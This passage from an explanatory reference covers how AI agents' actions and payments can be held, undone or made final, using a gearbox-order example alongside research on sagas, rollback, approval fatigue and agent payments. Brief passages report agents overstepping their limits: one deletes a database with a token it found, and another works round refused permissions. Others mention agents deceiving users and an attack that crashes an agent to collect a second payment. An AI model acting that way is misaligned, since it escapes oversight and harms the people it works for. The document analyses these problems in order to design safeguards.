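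Say the agent proposes the order on Monday at 9:00. The software finds that the supplier and the price are within the mandate, and records the order as pending. A manager approves it at 11:00, and the software sends it. The supplier accepts cancellations until Wednesday at 9:00, when it starts building the gearbox.

If somebody notices the wrong shaft size at 10:00 on Monday, the factory can stop the order before it reaches the supplier. On Tuesday the factory can still cancel under the supplier's terms. By Thursday it has to ask for a return, and might get back $34,000 after a $6,000 fee.

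In this scheme the agent can only propose actions. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) uses the same division in a design for repairing online services. It restricts agents to seven types of action, and a separate program checks each proposal for scope and conflicts before anything runs. If the program rejects a proposal, the agent receives the rule it broke and can try again up to three times. A second agent reviews the proposals that pass. A check like this would catch an order above the spending limit, but it would catch the wrong shaft size only if somebody had given the program the correct size.

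Letting the agent cancel its own pending order seems safe, since nobody outside has relied on the order yet. Cancelling a released order may cost money, so a separate check makes more sense for those cancellations.

Some actions become final as soon as they are released. An email to an outsider, for example, can be stopped only while it is pending.

Two recent systems create a pending state without changing the outside services. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and holds back the effects of a group of actions. The software releases the effects if the group succeeds. If the group fails, it discards any it has not released and tries to compensate for the rest. *Cordon* (2026) adds a check on the whole group before release. This check exposed violations that existing defences missed because they examined one step at a time. For instance, an agent with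 a $25,000 limit might split the gearbox order into two $20,000 payments, each of which would pass by itself.

Holding back an action also delays its result. Until the supplier receives the order, there is no order number, so the agent can't book a freight firm that requires one.

### All together, or one step at a time

The factory also needs someone to deliver the gearbox and someone to install it. It wants all three bookings or none.

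Two-phase commit is the strict way to get this. A coordinating program first sends the supplier, the freight firm and the installers a request to prepare. Each checks that it can do its part, sets aside what it needs, and promises to go ahead on instruction. If all three promise, the program sends them an instruction to commit. If any refuses, it sends them all an instruction to abort, and they release what they had set aside. This resembles atomic settlement on T2S, where the bond and the cash move together or not at all.

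A participant that has promised cannot back out by itself. If the coordinator crashes before announcing its decision, the supplier must hold the gearbox without knowing whether it has a sale, and may turn away another buyer. Each participant must also support the "prepare" step, which an online shop with only a "buy" button does not.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser method, the saga, in 1987. A saga splits a long task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating action. If step 3 fails, the software compensates for step 2 and then for step 1. In general, if step *j* fails:

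T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁ have taken effect, so run Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Here T is a step and C is its compensating action. For the factory, T₁ orders the gearbox, T₂ books freight and T₃ books the installers. If no installers are available, the software cancels the freight and then the gearbox. It works in reverse because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the gearbox first, a truck might arrive to collect a gearbox the supplier had already sold to someone else.

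A saga doesn't restore the starting position exactly. If the freight firm charges $300 for the cancellation and the supplier $2,000, the factory ends up with no gearbox and $2,300 less. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the supplier's deadline has passed. It therefore helps to leave the step that is hardest to reverse until last. The factory could reserve the installers and the truck first, if both allow free cancellation, and order the gearbox once both are booked.

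### Sagas and undo stacks for agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to groups of agents. Chang and Geng chose it over two-phase commit, which adds coordination overhead and can leave agents blocked. Their main example is a trip with five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. The software records which bookings depend on which, so if a flight falls through, it can work out what else to cancel and replan only that part of the trip. Separate agents check the plan, because a model often fails to spot its own errors.

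Chang and Geng tested four models on two scheduling problems, a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, and changed the circumstances partway through. When a guest's flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 produced a plan that left a turkey unattended in the oven and served dinner half an hour late, although the instructions ruled out both. In the wedding problem, at 1:00pm an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule.

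Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, which they attribute to a permanent record of completed actions kept outside the model. They give no success rates, and the exercises involved no real bookings, so the experiments did not test whether the cancellations would have worked. Models have also improved greatly since the experiments in March 2025. The DeepSeek error is still a useful warning that an agent that loses track of a completed purchase, such as a gearbox, when it replans after a problem may buy the same thing again.

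Kang and colleagues later adapted SagaLLM's list of compensating actions into a guard for customer service agents. The guard raised the average task score in only seven of 18 combinations of model and business. The four weaker models improved on airline tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.211. Because the guard was an adaptation, these results don't show how SagaLLM itself would have performed.

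Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, used a stricter method for agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth can undo the repair. The first two can only read. Before each attempt, the system records the current state and calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

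The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that reflect how much each problem matters. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the service has not crashed and the score is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the repair stands. In another, a bad software image raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

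If every undo works perfectly and only one agent makes changes at a time, the score at the end of an attempt is never higher than it was when the failure was detected. Other agents see only the state before and after an attempt. But customers using the service could still notice the 30, even if it lasts only a few minutes.

STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmark suites, with each of three models. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, found that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

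The method suits cloud software because much of it can return to a recorded configuration. STRATUS keeps its undo reliable by blocking any action that can't be undone or replacing it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Under that rule, the factory's agent could order a gearbox only from a supplier that guaranteed the order could be cancelled.

### A second agent books the installers

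Suppose the factory's maintenance agent sees the gearbox order at 11:05 on Monday and books installers for the following Friday. The installers charge $6,000, or half that for a late cancellation. A third agent, which plans production, moves that Friday's work to another site. On Tuesday somebody notices that the gearbox has the wrong shaft size, and the factory cancels the order.

The supplier has lost nothing, but two agents have acted on a delivery that won't happen. They are like Bank B when it passes on money it has not yet received. Cancelling the first action now means cancelling the second and third as well, which database engineers call a cascading rollback.

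The factory could make the maintenance agent wait until the gearbox order is final. STRATUS does something similar by letting only one agent change the system at a time. Waiting prevents the cascade, but the delays add up. If four agents work in sequence and each action takes 48 hours to become final, the fourth agent can't start for six days.

The maintenance agent could instead start at once and mark its work as provisional. It might ask the installers to pencil in Friday and confirm on Wednesday. The factory's software would need to record that the booking depends on the gearbox order, much as SagaLLM records dependencies, so that it could find and cancel the booking if the order is cancelled. It would also have to correct what the agents remember, or a note that the gearbox arrives on Thursday would remain after the order was gone. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and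 colleagues, 2026) treats anything an agent observed as a result of an undone action as history that the agent must check again.

The provisional mark works well inside one company but is less useful with outsiders, because an installer who receives an ordinary booking has no reason to think it is provisional.

The third possibility is to make a firm booking and accept the risk. If one gearbox order in 20 is cancelled, the expected loss on the installers is 5% of $3,000, or $150, which is probably less than the cost of a later installation date. This calculation is misleading when many agents rely on the same order, because they all lose at once.

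The best option depends mostly on what the second agent is about to do. It can reasonably risk $150 on a booking if its own principal would bear the loss. It should wait before scrapping the old gearbox, because the factory could not run without a gearbox.

### Four conditions for finality

Writing for the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, specify a system that decides whether an agent has done what it was asked to do and what should happen to the money. Buyer and provider first sign a description of the task. Afterwards, several checkers examine the evidence, and the system combines their verdicts into a decision. That decision is provisional until it meets four conditions:

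final = (evidence ≥ floor) and (confidence ≥ minimum) and (no unresolved conflict) and (time now ≥ time of decision + appeal period)

All four must hold. Suppose the factory placed the $40,000 in escrow, where a third party holds it, and nobody noticed the wrong shaft size before delivery.

RAILS ranks evidence by who or what backs it. The agent's unsigned report ranks lowest, followed by its signed report. A witness's signature and a receipt from a disinterested outside system come next, and RAILS does not rank these two against each other. Attestations from secured hardware rank above both, and mathematical proofs rank highest. The parties choose in advance a floor, the lowest rank of evidence that counts. If they choose an outside receipt, a testing laboratory's signed measurement of 50 mm counts, but the agent's statement that the gearbox "matches the specification" does not. A checker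 that relied even partly on the agent's statement gets no vote.

The verdict's confidence figure must be above a minimum that the parties set. The system calculates this figure from how much of the checkers' vote supports the verdict, with each checker's vote weighted by its past reliability. If the minimum is 0.90 and the figure is 0.95, the gearbox decision passes. The parties or the system's operator choose how to calculate the figure, so 0.95 does not necessarily mean a 95% chance of being right.

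**A decision cannot become final while findings conflict.** One checker finds that the purchase was within the agent's mandate, and another finds that the gearbox doesn't fit. These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. If two laboratories reported different diameters for the same part, somebody, perhaps a human arbiter, would have to resolve the disagreement first.

If the system issues its decision on Monday at noon and the appeal period is 48 hours, the decision can become final when the period expires on Wednesday at noon. If the supplier appeals with evidence that the laboratory measured a different gearbox, the checkers start again and the system issues a new decision.

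Here, the decision that the agent failed at its task becomes final. The supplier delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so that decision doesn't settle whether the supplier must return the money, which depends on what the parties agreed. The escrow also matters because RAILS requires any payment made on a provisional decision to be reversible. If a payment is instant and irreversible, the system can only identify the failure and estimate the loss.

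The formula also sets an earliest time for finality but no latest time. Principle 8 requires settlement by the end of the value date, whereas a dispute over the gearbox could last for weeks and then close without any decision. The factory and the supplier therefore know the rule in advance but don't know when finality will occur.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that the system compares the result only with the signed description. If the procurement agent had written "50 mm" into that description, the gearbox would have passed every check.

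### A perfect score on invented cases

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan built a reference version of RAILS and tested it on 180 invented cases. Nine models from four companies judged whether work was complete, first alone and then as checkers within RAILS. When a model working alone saw only another agent's report that the work was done, it approved between zero and 96.7% of the defective work, depending on the model, while with RAILS the share was zero for all nine.

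RAILS could not have approved any of this work, because its rule excludes unsupported reports whether they are true or false. The more informative result is that, in 30 pairs of identically worded cases, one honest and one defective, no model approved the honest case more often than the defective one. The four models that approved no defective work when judging alone approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work.

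A strict minimum standard of evidence therefore rejects a lot of good work. In a simulation of tasks worth between $1 and $100,000, no tasks were approved when evidence was limited and every task required evidence at least as strong as that from secured hardware. Lowering the minimum for small tasks raised approvals to 40.7%, while tasks accounting for 99.9% of the money still required evidence at that level or higher. The gearbox would presumably fall under the stricter requirement. Secured hardware can confirm the results of a software test, but it is harder to see how it would confirm the diameter of a hole in a piece of steel.

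RAILS also never settled below its floor in about 1.23 million simulated attacks. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say this confirms that the software follows its specification. They have not yet tested RAILS on real payments between agents.

### One order, two gearboxes

A pending state doesn't help if the agent loses its record of having sent an order. Many agents run on software that saves checkpoints so they can resume from an earlier point after a crash. Resuming restores the agent's memory to that point, but the supplier still has any order the agent sent after it.

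An ordinary program usually protects against duplicate orders by attaching a unique identifier to its request. If the connection drops, it resends the request with the same identifier, so the supplier recognises the duplicate and does not build a second gearbox.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed how this fails when the agent creates the identifier. A restored agent rewrites its request and may generate a new identifier, so the recipient treats it as a new order. They tested an agent that made transfers through a simulated bank. It paid twice in all ten trials in which it returned to a checkpoint, and in none of the ten trials without a checkpoint. A payee that also runs a service the agent calls after paying, such as one that confirms receipts, could deliberately send back a reply that crashes the agent and get paid again.

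The experiment was small and used one model, but the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects, including duplicate emails and charges, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

The factory could avoid ordering a second gearbox by mistake if its purchasing software assigned the identifier when the order became pending and stored it where restoring a checkpoint could not erase it. The identifier could come from the factory's internal request for a gearbox, so if the agent later proposed another order for the same request, the software would recognise the duplicate. A factory that wanted two gearboxes would create a second request.

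Zheng and colleagues propose a fix, ACRFence, that would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a model would compare each new action with the log. If the intent was the same, the agent would receive the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the recipient or the amount had changed, ACRFence would block the action until somebody explicitly approved a new course. Zheng and colleagues had not built it, and the comparing model could make mistakes. A later system, REMIT, uses the same kind of fix, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026).

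Approvals also need protection against reuse. Suppose the manager approves the gearbox with a code that works once. If somebody rewinds the agent to the moment before it used the code, the code will appear unused, and the agent could use it for a different order. In the ACRFence experiments, both attempts to reuse a code succeeded when the receiving service checked only that the code was genuine. The service rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used codes.

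### Who could set the rule?

A payment system has an operator, and banks must accept its rulebook to join. The gearbox supplier has not agreed to any such rules and may not know that an agent placed the order. An agent on the open web might deal with hundreds of such firms, each with its own terms, so it is unclear who, if anyone, could set a finality point.

Before an order is released, the factory can hold it for two hours in its own software without anyone else's agreement. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives this role to the company that runs the agent. The company's software can pause, defer or modify an action, narrow the agent's powers, or refer the matter to a person. An agent can pass on only part of its own authority, so a $40,000 limit cannot become $60,000 when it delegates to another agent. Tallam also lists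 rolling back an action that has already taken effect, but the factory would need the supplier's cooperation to do that.

The platform that runs the agent could enforce the waiting period for many customers at once, but only if it controls every way the agent can reach outside systems. Atomix, for example, works with unmodified tools only if all calls pass through its own connecting software. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database contacted Railway directly with a token it had found, so a waiting period elsewhere would not have stopped it. A platform therefore needs to keep credentials away from the agent as well as hold its actions.

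After release, the supplier is in the best position to set the rule, because it knows when it will start cutting steel and only it can honour a cancellation. It will choose terms that suit itself, and it may describe them badly, as Railway did. If suppliers published their deadlines in machine-readable form, an agent could compare them on cancellation terms as well as on price.

A marketplace is the closest equivalent to a payment system operator, because it can require buyers and suppliers to accept the same rules before they trade. RAILS gives marketplaces some of an operator's duties, such as publishing standard task descriptions with minimum evidence requirements that the parties cannot lower. But it leaves open who would approve the checkers and who could challenge a decision after the appeal period. Payment systems have established answers to such questions, partly because central banks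 require them.

The objection is therefore much stronger after release than before it. When an agent deals with a firm that has published no cancellation terms, its principal should assume that release is final and check everything beforehand. If the gearbox supplier is such a firm, the factory has until 11:00 on Monday to notice the wrong shaft size.

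## How long should an unwind window last?

An unwind window is a fixed period in which someone has the right to cancel or reverse an action. Cardholders commonly have 120 days to dispute a purchase. US stock exchanges usually allow 30 minutes to dispute a mistaken trade, because a share may be resold within seconds. Their rules on mistaken trades are the closest precedent for errors made by machines.

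### Thirty minutes to complain

Exchanges call a trade "clearly erroneous" if it has an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the security. According to an old notice from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, one reason for the rule on such trades was a trade 10 points away from the best quoted price, which the other party refused to cancel even though it was plainly a mistake.

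Under the rule that Nasdaq (2022) made permanent, a member firm can ask for a review if it sent an order by mistake, for itself or a customer. It normally has 30 minutes from the trade to complain, but Nasdaq may accept a complaint for up to an hour if the price was extreme. An official generally decides within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day. If the complaint succeeds, the trade is void, so this is an unwind rather than a compensating action.

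The price must also differ from the previous sale by a minimum percentage:

| Price of the previous sale | Regular hours | Before and after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |

Suppose a stock last traded at $100, and at 6pm a firm's software sells some shares for $93. That price is 7% below the last trade, so the firm can ask Nasdaq to cancel the sale. If the software had sold them for $95, the sale would stand.

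These percentages now matter mostly outside regular trading hours (9:30am to 4pm). Since 2013, exchanges have set price bands around each stock's recent price during regular hours and blocked trades outside them. In 2022 they largely stopped reviewing trades inside the bands. *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, gives Nasdaq's argument that preventing a bad trade could protect investors better than cancelling it afterwards. FINRA has a similar rule.

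A few exceptions remain, mainly for securities without bands, failures of an exchange's systems, and bands based on a wrong price. Suppose a company replaces every ten of its $5 shares with one share, which should then be worth about $50. If the new share opens at $5 by mistake, the bands allow trades between $4.50 and $5.50, about a tenth of the right price.

The exchanges were due to start overnight trading on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) widens the price bands at night, generally to 20% either side of the day's last prices. A stock that closed at $100 and had reached $104 by 7:45pm could trade between $80 and $124.80. Nasdaq also keeps its clearly erroneous rules at night, with a dedicated team to handle complaints, according to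 the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 2 and 3* (2026).

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The exchanges adopted firmer thresholds after 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told Congress about a stock that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40. Computers had probably matched orders to sell at any price with placeholder bids that nobody expected to use. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped those trades.

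After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40pm and 3:00pm at prices more than 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40pm. The cancellations covered more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

Take a stock that was at $40 at 2:40pm. Somebody who sold it at $15 got the shares back, because that was 62.5% below the 2:40pm price, but somebody who sold at $17 did not and was $23 a share worse off.

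The cancellations could also hurt people who had made no mistake. Suppose a trader bought shares at $15 and resold them at $30, and the exchange then cancelled the purchase but not the sale. The trader still had to deliver shares. If the price was back at $40, buying replacements turned a gain of $15 a share into a loss of $10.

Traders had to allow for possible cancellations while prices were still falling. FOW reports that when firms' automated systems shut down, the firms considered this possibility, among other factors, before deciding what to do. The official report on the crash, in an extract published by TraderPlanet, found that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. Many interviewees objected to the 60% threshold and to how opaquely the exchanges had applied it. If the threshold had been announced in advance, everyone would have known which trades would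 stand, though some sellers would have been just as badly off.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, new software at the broker Knight Capital set off a defective function that did not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC. The SEC's order found that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million.

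The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the 154 stocks. When an error affects 20 or more securities within minutes, the price threshold for cancelling trades rises to 30%, and most of Knight's trades fell below it. Knight's main mistake was the quantity it traded. The firms on the other side had no reason to think a purchase close to the market price was an error.

A 30-minute deadline also works better for a single mistyped order than for a fault that runs for 45 minutes. If Knight had complained only when the fault stopped, it would have missed the deadline for trades made in the first 15 minutes.

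Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, its system sent employees 97 automated emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

### What a price threshold can and cannot catch

A fixed threshold lets an official decide quickly, from a trade's price and time, without investigating what the sender intended. It also makes it harder for a firm to falsely claim a mistake when a trade turns out badly. An older Nasdaq guide warned that a firm's saying it had made a mistake might not be enough, and Nasdaq now charges $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the first two in a month.

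The threshold leaves out anyone whose mistake happens at a normal price. A firm that buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 has made an obvious error, but it will usually have to keep them. In the earlier factory example, a price threshold could catch an agent that paid $400,000 for a $40,000 gearbox, but not one that paid $40,000 for a gearbox with the wrong shaft size. To catch that, somebody has to compare the order with the specification, which takes time.

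### A simple model of the best window

How much time is worth allowing depends on the size of the possible loss, the speed of the checks and the cost of waiting. The following model is this reference's own illustration. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that an action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action becomes final.
- *λ* is the rate per hour at which checks find an error, so the average time to find one is 1/*λ* hours.
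- *c* is the cost of each hour's delay.

The chance that an error is still hidden after *T* hours is e^(−λT). If cancelling within the window is free, then:

expected cost = pLe^(−λT) + cT

The first part is the expected loss from errors that nobody finds in time, which shrinks as the window gets longer. The second is the cost of waiting, which grows. At the start, each extra hour saves about pLλ. If that is no more than *c*, there should be no window. Otherwise the window should last until another moment of waiting costs as much as it saves, which happens when pLλe^(−λT) = c. The best length is therefore:

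T* = ln(pLλ/c)/λ

Suppose one gearbox order in 100 is wrong, a wrong order wastes the full $40,000, checks find an error after two hours on average, and each hour's delay costs $20. Then *λ* is 0.5 and *pLλ* is $200 an hour. The best window is ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 hours, with an expected cost of $132 per order. The expected cost is $400 with no window and $480 with a 24-hour window.

For a $100 order with the same checks and a delay cost of $1 an hour, waiting saves only 50 cents an hour at first, so the best window is zero.

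The best window lengthens slowly as the potential loss grows. A $400,000 gearbox would justify a window of 9.2 hours, only twice the window for a $40,000 one. A right to return the goods shortens the window, because the factory stands to lose less. If the supplier would take back the $40,000 gearbox for a $6,000 fee, the factory should wait only about 49 minutes.

Changing the speed of the checks has a larger effect:

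| Average time to find an error | Best window for the $40,000 order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | $400 |
| 20 hours | None | $400 |
| 10 hours | 6.9 hours | $339 |
| 2 hours | 4.6 hours | $132 |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | $2.70 |

If nobody checks the order during the window, the window only delays it. When checks are fast, most of the benefit comes early, so the window can be short. Slow checks can justify a longer window, but with these numbers the best length is never more than about 7.4 hours, however fast or slow the checks are.

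The last row is optimistic because the model assumes that checks would eventually find every error. Software that compares the shaft size with the specification may find a wrong size within a minute, but it will never find a wrong delivery address if it doesn't check the address. If the two-hour checks could find only half of all errors, the best window would fall to 3.2 hours, and $200 of the expected loss would remain however long the factory waited.

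### Shared faults, attackers and suppliers

The model treats each order separately, but agents running the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose the factory's agents place 100 gearbox orders a day. If errors are independent, about one order a day is wrong. If the errors all come from a shared fault that appears on one day in 100, every order is wrong on that day and $4 million is at risk. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the factory might not survive losing that much in one day.

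A shared fault can also be easier to find, since one bad order may expose the rest. That helps only if somebody can stop all the pending orders at once. In the meantime, a cap on the total value that agents can release in an hour would limit the damage, even if each order looked normal by itself. Knight's fault shows why a limit on each order is not enough.

An attacker can act when nobody is checking orders, which makes the average speed of the checks irrelevant. If the factory's reviewers leave at 6pm on Friday, an order placed then clears a 4.6-hour window before 11pm, and nobody sees it until Monday. The factory could count only the hours when a reviewer is on duty toward the window, much as the British power to hold suspicious payments counts business days. This would also delay honest weekend orders, so it makes more sense for large or unusual ones.

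Third, *c* may leave out costs that fall on others. While an order is still inside the factory's software, the factory bears most of the cost of waiting. Once the supplier has the order, a right to cancel may force the supplier to keep a production slot open. If that costs the supplier $30 an hour, the full cost of delay is $50 an hour and the best window falls from 4.6 hours to 2.8. The factory would still prefer 4.6 hours if it didn't have to pay for the slot. A cancellation fee, or a higher price for a longer window, would make the factory take the supplier's cost into account.

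### Do people read what they approve?

For many agents, a person must approve an action before it happens. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems for supervising a coding agent. In one, the reviewer gets five requests and reads each carefully. In the other, the reviewer gets hundreds of requests for routine actions and, by the three-hundredth, approves a malicious one out of habit. The second system nominally has more oversight but produces a worse result.

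Accident reports suggest that many users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a prompt might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. These are reports of damage, so they can't show how many accidents the prompts prevented.

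*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore grant permissions that the user never really considered. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit.

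Even a careful reviewer may lack the facts needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that those facts may not be in the action itself. The gearbox order looks fine unless the manager also has the specification. The paper also cites recent research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and other work showing that an agent may carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

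Commercial agents offer few good alternatives to asking the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five agents and found that often the only alternative was to let another AI model review the requests, which gave the user little or no control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies a third option, in which people without a software background write rules about consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. The agent asks only when a rule requires it. This could reduce the number of prompts, but a rule written in advance may not fit a later situation.

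The number of requests matters because reviewers have limited time. The guard in the reversibility study would have requested approval more than once per ordinary run on average. Suppose the factory's reviewer takes two hours on average to find an error when ten gearbox orders are pending. If 100 orders are pending and the reviewer divides the same attention equally among them, the average rises to 20 hours and the best window falls from 4.6 hours to zero. If 90 of the 100 are small orders for office supplies, the factory should release those immediately so the reviewer can check the ten gearbox orders.

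## When is a payment made by an AI agent final?

The factory in the earlier examples could hold an order in its own software for as long as it liked. An agent that shops for one person usually pays through a card network or a blockchain, which generally applies the same finality rules as it would if the person paid directly. The new step comes before the payment, when software records what the principal allowed the agent to buy.

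### What agents can buy

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can shop on ordinary websites. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. Fewer people can use ChatGPT Wallet, the feature that lets Dots pay. It started on 13 November with US Pro subscribers and now also covers eligible US Plus subscribers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026).

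With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Shops handle refunds and card issuers handle disputes, according to a Korean summary of OpenAI's help page, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026). OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits they set.

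*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists similar services from Amazon, whose "Buy for Me" completes purchases on other companies' websites, and Google, which has a checkout inside its Gemini assistant. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), some sellers refuse agents, including United Airlines, which said in November that it would block them from booking tickets, and Amazon, which stops them buying on its own platform. A shop's fraud software may also decline or cancel a purchase that the user approved.

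The best evidence on volumes comes from a failed product, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which launched in September 2025 and let people buy inside a ChatGPT conversation. It began with Etsy sellers, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million Shopify merchants would soon follow. By March 2026 only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

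In Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026), Etsy said the feature had not produced many sales. A Walmart executive said shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside the chat as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. Instacart said a very small percentage of its orders came directly through AI agents.

These figures are a weak guide to sales in December because they concern an earlier product and come from retailers that would rather keep shoppers on their own sites. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but that number includes everyone who uses it for any purpose. Many stablecoin ledgers are public, but they show only transfers between addresses, so a customer's payment looks the same as a developer's test or a company's transfer to itself.

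### A card purchase through AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is a format for recording what an agent may buy. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate records what the principal is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate authorises the payment. If Anna asks her agent for a laptop charger and it finds one for $60, the Checkout Mandate records the charger and the Payment Mandate authorises the $60 payment.

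The agent fills in both mandates but cannot sign them for Anna. It passes them to a screen that no AI agent controls, which the protocol calls a trusted surface. The screen shows Anna the details and collects her signature. According to the payments company Eco, the agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the firm that holds her card details, and to the card network if one is involved. If they accept it, the agent receives a payment credential. It gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the checkout matches the one it created and asks its payment processor to start the payment.

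No money has moved yet. From here on, this is an ordinary card purchase. Anna's bank puts a hold on the $60, and the shop claims it, typically when it ships the charger. The network nets that claim against others, and the banks usually settle a day or two later.

AP2 adds evidence to this process but does not change the network's finality rules. The shop issues a receipt for the checkout, and the processor issues one for the payment. Either side can produce the mandates and receipts in a dispute. That evidence could also count against Anna. If she complains that she received the wrong charger, the shop can show that she signed for that exact model.

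Anna may not have seen the charger model at all if she let the agent buy while she was away. According to Eco, an open Payment Mandate can set a budget, a price range, a list of permitted payees and a range of dates. The agent chooses the charger after she has signed. AP2 calls its principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". Her signature proves which limits she agreed to, but the agent still has to infer which charger she meant.

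### A stablecoin payment through x402

Suppose the agent first needs to check which chargers fit Anna's laptop, and a data service sells a compatibility list for 50 cents. A card payment that small may not be worth processing. The service could instead use x402, a standard that lets a website request payment from a program, using the "402 Payment Required" code that the web's designers reserved decades ago.

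The agent requests the list, and the service replies with the amount, the currency and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs an approval to transfer 50 cents in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. This approval usually works only once and expires after a set time. The agent then repeats its request with the approval attached.

A firm called a facilitator then submits the transfer to the blockchain for the service, and may pay the network's fee. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, explains that x402 counts the payment as complete once a block includes the transfer. The service then returns the list. Anna's side can still cancel an unused approval, but the cancellation would have to get into a block before the transfer does.

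| | Card purchase through AP2 | USDC payment through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Anna signs both mandates | The agent's wallet signs an approval for one transfer |
| When money moves | When the banks settle, often a day or two after the shop claims it | When a block includes the transfer, often within seconds |
| When the payer can no longer withdraw | In the EU and UK, when Anna consents to the shop's charge | When a block includes the transfer |
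| When it is final | When the card network's settlement rules say so | Depends on the blockchain, and the law may not say |
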